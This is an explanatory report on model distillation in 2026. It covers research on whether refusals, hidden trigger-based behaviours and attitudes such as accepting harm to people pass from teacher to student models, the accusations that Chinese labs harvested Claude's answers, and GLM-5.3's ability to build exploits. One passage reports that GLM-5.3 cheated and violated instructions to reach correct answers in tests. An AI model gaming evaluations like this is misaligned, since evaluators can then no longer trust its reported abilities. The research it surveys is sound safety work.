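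Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

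$$s = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The product is never negative, so the step never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student has a different base model, it responds differently to weight changes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

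This result covers one small training step with access to the teacher's full output, whereas a real student takes thousands of steps on sampled text. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism in language models remains unclear and that the researchers considered traits such as a favourite animal simplistic. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA but covers only open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

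### How much of a teacher's weakness passes on

Weakened refusals, unlike a preference for owls, would be harmful for a student to inherit. In June 2026, König and colleagues measured how much of this weakening passes from teacher to student. They suppressed refusals in two chat models by different amounts while the models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers and sent each copy 100 harmful requests. The table omits the mildest setting, which hardly affected the teachers.

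| Teacher's refusals | Llama 2 teacher complied | Llama 2 student complied | Qwen2.5 teacher complied | Qwen2.5 student complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slightly weakened | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Very strongly weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They summarize the result as a transfer ratio, the rise in the student's compliance divided by the rise in the teacher's:

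$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of intact teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{intact teacher}}$$

In the last row, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4) \approx 0.61$ for Qwen and about 0.32 for Llama. The Qwen student's compliance increased as soon as its teacher's rose appreciably, while the Llama student's did not rise much until its teacher had almost stopped refusing.

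It is less certain that the transfer was subliminal in Cloud and colleagues' sense, because the answers to the harmless prompts were ordinary prose, not lists of numbers. A teacher with suppressed refusals may give fewer warnings or sound more eager, and a student could copy those visible traits. The very strong setting also turned 19% of the Llama teacher's test replies into unusable text, which makes that row less reliable. König and colleagues did not check whether disturbing the teacher in a way unrelated to refusals would have had a similar effect. They also trained every student with a form of LoRA, so the dispute over LoRA applies to their results too.

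In the first row, where the teacher was intact, the students kept nearly all of their refusals, even though their training data contained only helpful answers to harmless prompts. Other chat models lost far more after training on similar material. An obvious difference is that these students learned from text that their own original versions had written. They already gave such text a high probability, so minimizing the loss required little change to them. The small dataset may also have helped preserve the refusals.

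Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested a narrower kind of refusal. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, then trained students from the same model families without showing them any triggered refusals. On requests with the best-performing trigger, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused about 1% of the time, the same as before training. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused between 19% and 85.5% of the time. In a separate part of the study, the teachers also trained on exam questions, and students picked up some of that knowledge through text.

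Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each property affects the teacher's text. Exam knowledge slightly affects many answers, while a refusal that depends on a trigger affects none until the trigger appears. Ordinary safety refusals are also conditional on a harmful request, which may be why a student that sees only harmless exchanges learns so little about them. Someone who distils a closed model gets text without probabilities, which is the weaker of the two channels.

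### Teachers and students from different families

CTGT's test of July 2026, described earlier, used a teacher and student from different companies, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the American model gpt-oss-120b. To measure censorship, Yu and colleagues wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a topic that is sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the killings at Tiananmen and Gwangju. Four judge models from different American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. Comparing the scores within each pair helps distinguish a model that avoids China's sensitive subjects from one that avoids all painful subjects.

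DeepSeek had a 45-point gap on the 76 political pairs. On the same pairs, the gap for gpt-oss was 0.4 points before training on DeepSeek's financial reasoning and −1.4 afterwards, which is no meaningful change. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the theory was that gpt-oss would inherit some censorship through a form of subliminal learning. But Cloud and colleagues' finding would predict no such inheritance, because the two models do not share a base.

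Another result weakens the test. CTGT also trained a version of gpt-oss on its own corrected answers, without DeepSeek's text, and it became just as good at finance. DeepSeek's text may therefore have changed the student very little, leaving few opportunities for censorship to transfer with the skill.

Other traits have also passed between model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and maths questions, and the researchers trained separate student models on each version's answers, using only the correct ones. They then tested the students in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a risk to people. IBM's Granite avoided the harmful choice 52% of the time after learning from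 the cautious teacher and 28% of the time after learning from the other teacher. For a student from an older Qwen family, the figures were 59% and 31%.

Much of this difference came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ones as ordinary as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the loss, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23 points to 10. A developer who checked such data for dangerous content would find nothing wrong.

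The students showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but the two teachers had hardly differed on those tests either, so this is weak evidence that refusals don't transfer this way. The effect was smaller when Tang and Yen started from a Mistral teacher, and it nearly vanished for one student.

Transfer between model families is easier to understand when the trait is visible in the text. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained students on the reasoning traces of a Qwen model that had learned to rationalize risky choices. Students from Google's Gemma family and a Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to do the same. But the outcome varies with the teacher. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a model tuned on replies from Claude identified itself as Claude in more than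 half of its answers, compared with 2.8% after tuning on human-written replies. Replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on how the model identified itself.

### When refusals weaken, survive or pass on

A student model that already refuses harmful requests is most likely to lose those refusals when it trains on a large set of helpful answers to everyday instructions, in the chat format that people will later use. It does not matter much whether a teacher model wrote the answers. Adding a teacher's answers to harmful requests can make the loss of refusals worse if many of them are careful, partial answers that the student is not capable enough to imitate well.

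Refusals survive best when the new training changes the student little. In these experiments, this happened when the training data was a small set of text from the student's original model, or narrow material such as school maths. Including plain refusals in the training data also helps, and it made two of Zhang and colleagues' three students safer than they were originally. *SafeSteer* and other repair methods build on this by teaching refusals deliberately.

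A teacher's refusals, or its lack of them, transfer most reliably when the student trains on the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Transfer through answers to harmless questions is also a serious possibility when the two share a base model, particularly if the student can be trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Without a shared base, the evidence is mixed. Some general attitudes transfer, but no experiment covered here has shown a closed model's refusals doing so through answers to harmless questions.

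A developer who distils Claude or GPT into another company's open-weight model usually starts from a different base model than the teacher's, has no access to the teacher's token probabilities, and trains on answers to questions about programming, maths or office work. Under those conditions, the student is unlikely to learn the teacher's refusals. It will probably also lose some of its own if it started as a safety-tuned chat model, whereas a base model has few refusals to begin with.

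## The accusations against Chinese developers in 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. During 2026 it accused seven Chinese companies of getting Claude's answers anyway, mostly through accounts with false identities, and training their own models on them. The US government made similar accusations and added an eighth company. The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Most of the eight companies publish open-weight models, so anything they took from Claude may now be in files that anyone can download.

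### The first accusations, February to July

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax and Moonshot mainly collected programming and agentic work, while DeepSeek collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

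Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

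None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

PC Gamer reported that a White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models, and that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". On 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation than its first in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne carried its report as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic wrote that people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had made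 more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of "stealing proprietary US technology". US officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled several American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the accusation implied that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that the officials had not backed them up (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

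Xian's answer is weaker than it sounds. Fable was already available before 12 June, when Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to disable it worldwide, so 1 July was apparently when access returned. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers during fine-tuning, in the last weeks before release. Still, the short time available makes it less likely that Fable's answers explain most of what K3 can do.

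### The joint advisory of 8 September

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in a joint cybersecurity advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.AI outside China) had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

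The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Teacher that the advisory lists for R1 and V3 | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
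| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those updates. That would explain the listing of Claude 3.7 and perhaps Sonnet 4, but not GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the middle of the year. The entry for MiniMax has the same problem, since its M2 model came out in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro, one of its listed teachers.

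Moonshot's entry also includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets people build on them. It lists one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as "Nano Banana".

These mistakes look like careless compilation rather than invention. But the DeepSeek entry gives no number of exchanges and no account records, so readers can judge it only by the list. The mistakes make the advisory much weaker support for the claim that Claude or GPT-5 helped produce the original R1.

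### Anthropic's September totals

Anthropic published its own, longer account the same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
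| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February.

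Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in the September total should not be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the periods overlap. The letter's total averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If both totals are right, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July, which is possible given that Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled after the period the letter covers, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed.

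Anthropic says that Alibaba used answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Qwen is now one of the two most common starting points for uncensored models on Hugging Face, so if the accusation is true, Claude has probably influenced those models to some extent too. Alibaba mainly wanted to improve programming and long agentic tasks, while Zhipu also wanted cybersecurity skills.

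The joint advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic owns Fable and could see who used it, but the entry on Moonshot in its September report describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus and does not mention Fable. The only company the report describes as going after Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from somebody else, and the government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. Without that evidence, the accusation about K3, the most prominent of the summer, has less public support than the others.

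### What the collected answers mean for refusals

Anthropic argued in February that models built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and repeated in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". This is certain for filters and account checks, and plausible for refusals, since requests involving programming, tool use and reasoning give Claude few reasons to refuse and so would produce few refusals for another model to learn from.

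The accused companies can do their own safety tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1, and neither of Anthropic's reports includes tests of how often these companies' models refuse requests. The outputs a campaign took from Claude are therefore poor evidence of how the finished model handles a harmful request.

Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can give a student model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It says this happens because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. It doesn't name the models it tested or give figures showing how large the effect was.

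In February, DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek was using a closed model to write evasions for its own model. Hartford did the reverse when he removed ChatGPT's refusals from his data.

### The Reuters review of Chinese documents

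All the figures so far come from Anthropic or the US government. In November, Reuters published evidence independent of both, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, making 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents on programming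 problems. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These descriptions come from the developers themselves, so they are hard to dispute. They show that distilling American models is a normal method in Chinese research and industry, but they don't confirm Anthropic's accusations. The projects that Reuters describes in detail are small. One paper has 10,750 examples, while Anthropic alleges 151 million exchanges through false accounts. Several of the projects used models that were already old, and the researchers wrote openly about their work.

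The documents are also relevant to the agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew. In its papers, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it does not tell companies to distil American models. Beijing could therefore have known that the industry uses this common technique without knowing about a particular covert campaign.

### The trade in access and logs

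People in China can buy access to Claude or GPT from resellers, who run what the trade calls "transfer stations". A reseller controls a large pool of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment cards, and passes its customers' requests through them. Some resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

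Many customers for resold access have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's September report mentions a studio that used it to run more than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people, and scientists who wanted help with grant applications. An ordinary programmer in Shanghai would use the same kind of service.

A reseller sits between the customer and the model, so it can save both the questions and the answers and sell them for additional income. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes proxy operators who harvest users' requests and sell the logs as training data. According to Anthropic, the AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. Anthropic reasonably infers from this that MiniMax wanted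 the logs, but it does not report seeing them in MiniMax's training data.

Vicuna's developers also trained on other people's conversations with ChatGPT, but those people had chosen to post them on ShareGPT. A reseller's customers usually don't know that anyone is keeping a copy of their conversations.

Because of this market, a provider's total for a company could be too low or too high. A company that buys logs never contacts the provider, so the provider's count for that company does not include this use of Claude. Resellers also mix the traffic of many customers, so a provider may blame a laboratory for someone else's requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It evidently believes it can tell the companies' requests apart, but it does not say how often it gets this wrong.

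### Customers' data

Some of the exchanges began with requests from people who had not asked to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests over ten days in one instance. It says DeepSeek did the same to selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

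The requests contained whatever customers had typed. One person, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance footage of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer exposed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies. An IT operator's requests through DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's conversations held names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Many of these users had reached its model through services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic saw no sign that any of the data belonged to Americans.

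Xiaomi had offered the model, MiMo-V2-Pro, in a free trial and then extended the trial. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that the company ran the trial to collect conversations. But free trials are ordinary marketing, and the timing is just as consistent with Xiaomi deciding to use the conversations after the trial had started.

Anthropic says these practices probably break privacy laws and the companies' own terms. If its account is right, the customers' data also reached Anthropic, in another country, and its investigators read some of the data and published descriptions of it. Anthropic withheld the names, but the customers had not agreed to this use of their data either.

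Passing requests to another model also affects research. Anyone who measured Kimi's ability or refusals through Moonshot's own service at the time may have been partly testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights do not have this problem.

### The replies from China, and the charge of double standards

The fullest replies have come from the Chinese government. In response to the July accusations about Kimi K3, its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also said that distillation is common among companies in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if distillation is common practice in China, the ministry needs to explain why companies would avoid using the strongest available models as teachers.

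Chinese officials were more flexible in private. Reuters reported that US and Chinese officials had discussed the subject in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but it made no concrete commitment.

The ministry answered the joint advisory within a day (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext, and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards" (KLKN-TV, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, had already called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in an interview published in *Anthropic's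 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months after that interview.

The charge of double standards has some merit. American companies trained their models on books, articles and web pages without the owners' permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over pirated copies of their books. Anthropic could fairly reply that reading a public web page is different from opening thousands of accounts with stolen cards, but that would be a poor answer to the complaint about pirated books.

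American developers have also broken this kind of terms. According to the newsletter Interconnects, academics and open-model builders in the United States worried for years about training on OpenAI's outputs, but no provider acted against the smaller ones. A reader of the newsletter added that Anthropic's engineers can learn from the methods and weights that Chinese companies publish, while closed models offer no comparable benefit in return.

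None of this shows that the accusations are false, since a company with a bad record on other people's data can still be right about who is using its service. The double standard matters more for the question of what, if anything, the accused companies owe. Fortune (2026) described the February accusation as one of breaching "corporate law", but Anthropic cited only its terms of service and regional restrictions in its post.

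### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic holds the account records, and outsiders cannot check them without its help. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on advanced chips. In February it argued that people were wrongly taking Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, since much of that progress came from American models. That argument is stronger if distillation is widespread. Anthropic sent its June letter to senators just before a hearing.

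There are still good reasons to believe the main claim. The accusations include specific companies, periods, models and numbers, which makes them easier to disprove than a vague complaint. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and other companies' observations supported some of Anthropic's attributions. The accused companies had a clear motive, because they were short of chips and Claude was unusually good at agentic work. Reuters also found papers in which Chinese researchers described the basic method.

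The joint advisory adds less evidence than readers might expect from three government agencies, because the agencies may have relied heavily on what the American companies told them rather than on their own intelligence. If so, the advisory and Anthropic's reports are largely the same evidence.

Several Chinese developers very likely collected Claude's answers on a large scale through accounts they were not allowed to have. The exact totals are less certain. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published the evidence needed to support the claims about Beijing's knowledge and about Fable's role in Kimi K3.

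### How much distillation contributed

The agencies infer from "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" that distillation is the core of these companies' work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told Congress in written testimony in April that the campaigns are serious but don't fully explain the companies' progress, since distillation can improve a model only so far and the same companies publish genuine innovations.

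Nathan Lambert of Interconnects tried to put a size on the February figures. Moonshot and MiniMax together made about 16.4 million exchanges. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each,

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 \approx 164 \text{ billion}, \qquad 16.4 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410 \text{ billion},$$

which he gave as roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for the dataset behind R1's six students is 4 billion tokens, and a more generous 8,000 tokens per example would make it 6.4 billion. Even against the larger number, Lambert's estimate is between 23 and 63 times as big. He considered it enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he thought that expanding it tenfold would be reasonable.

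The same assumption gives implausibly large results for Alibaba. Its 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 235 times the larger estimate for R1's dataset. That seems like more fine-tuning data than a developer could use, so most of those exchanges probably never became separate training examples.

Agentic work explains part of this. Suppose Claude fixes a fault in a program in 50 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 300 from Claude and 700 from files and test results. The provider counts 50 exchanges. The developer gets one example of 50,000 tokens, of which Claude wrote 15,000. But each new request normally sends the whole record so far back to the model, so the 50 requests together carry

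$$1{,}000 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 49) = 1{,}225{,}000$$

tokens, about 25 times the length of the finished example. These numbers are invented, but anyone who multiplies exchanges by their average length will count the same text many times over.

Other exchanges produce little or no text for the student to imitate. When Claude grades an answer, for example, the developer gets a score. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning material that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba and SenseTime also used Claude as a programming assistant to build their training systems. That may have helped them a great deal, but it is not distillation, and any software company might use Claude the same way. Moonshot kept at least some of the replies it had passed to customers, though Anthropic does not say what share.

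A small number of exchanges can still be useful to a developer. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter much for its next model, V4, and guessed that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing. But the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples worth collecting, and Gudibande and colleagues improved a model's factual answers with 6,000. A few good examples of a skill that the student model lacks can help it more than millions that repeat what it already knows. Anthropic says, again without giving figures, that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July came too late to affect the original V4, which the US government was already testing in April.

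Adding more of a teacher's answers can also make a student worse. Lambert says researchers have seen this many times, and that it is hard to predict because datasets interact in subtle ways. A developer has to experiment to find out which answers help, and Lambert expects that the Chinese companies have become good at this because they are short of chips. Paying for a closed model's answers is one way for them to get the benefit of computing power they can't buy.

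Measuring fairly how much a closed model's answers helped would require training two copies of the same base model with equal effort, one with those answers and one without. Only the accused companies could run that test on their own models. The closest public experiments have mixed results. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model gained far more from R1's text than the same base model did from reinforcement learning alone. In the finance experiment by Yu and colleagues, however, a model learned as much from its own corrected answers as from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's student was also small and far behind R1, its teacher. The accused companies' largest models are much closer in ability to the American ones, so they probably have less to gain from each answer.

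Reinforcement learning further limits what distillation can contribute, because another model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts, which take up most of the computing in that stage. Lambert judges from the companies' published research that they are very good at reinforcement learning. He concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in their later training, though he thought Anthropic had good reason to be concerned.

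That judgement came before the much larger totals of June and September, so it may now be somewhat too low. But the agencies' conclusion still does not follow from their evidence. A company can make 100 million exchanges and still get most of its model's ability from its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The public evidence better supports the narrower claim that Claude's answers saved these companies time and computing on particular skills, especially agentic programming.

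In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as providers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the core of Chinese development, cutting off access should make the Chinese models fall behind. By Raschka's estimate, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still only 93 days behind in early December, but nobody outside the companies knows how much access the Chinese developers had lost by then.

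## GLM-5.3 and the misuse of capable open models

A model's abilities limit the damage it can do without refusals, and most uncensored models are small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August 2026 and published the weights for about two weeks later, is far more capable. Anthropic and the US government both consider it unusually good at cyberattacks, so it is a better test than earlier models of how much more harm a model does when it lacks refusals.

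### How Zhipu trained and released it

According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected Claude's answers in June and July, shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, partly to gain cybersecurity skills. Zhipu also tried to collect answers from Fable, which has stronger safeguards against harmful cyber tasks than Anthropic's other models, but gave up. The safeguards may have protected Fable's answers, but they did not stop Zhipu from building a model with strong hacking skills a few weeks later.

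Anthropic's account also does not show that those skills came from Claude. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This sounds like the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for mathematics. That method needs no text from a teacher model, because a program can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check a maths answer. Claude's answers may have given GLM-5.3 a better start, but nobody outside Zhipu can say by how much.

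Zhipu itself warned that the model was good enough at hacking to be a risk. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep that requirement indefinitely, but Zhipu can't impose one now that it has published the weights.

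### From finding a flaw to building an attack

After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to turn it into a usable capability, such as reading memory that the program should keep private. Breaking into a well-protected program usually takes several of these capabilities, combined in a working sequence. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own.

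Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could do both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned in internal testing by its ability to turn flaws into such building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

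GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model that Anthropic has put in the same class. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could also build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has accused it of distilling Claude, so they have an interest in presenting the model as dangerous. But Zhipu's own results also show that the model is strong. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model available only to vetted organizations.

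| Test, with scores from Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (find flaws in code and confirm that they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turn known flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time. Between the second hour and the sixth, it completed 25 more tasks, compared with 66 for Mythos 5.

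Other evaluators agree that the model is strong. In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In July, CAISI had put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at about the level of Opus 4.6, so in a single release Zhipu appears to have gone from a model that could mostly just find flaws to one that could exploit them. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

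The security company Irregular got more mixed results. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it violated instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The benchmark scores may therefore overstate the model's skill.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with Firefox. The browser's developers publish fixes in the source code before the update reaches users, which gives anyone time to study a fix and identify the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and built a working exploit for each, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A user only had to visit a malicious page for the attack to work. Anthropic's testers reported that a reliable attack on Chrome cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, using the lighter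 GLM-5.3 Flash (Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026)). The two tests had different targets and set-ups, so the costs are not directly comparable.

Closed models are still ahead on cyber tests. Using an Epoch AI index that combines several of these tests, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, Raschka used a newer open-weight model and calculated a shorter gap for general ability, about three months.

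A model can also be closer to the frontier on one skill than on the whole index. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and it had trained the model for work close to exploit building.

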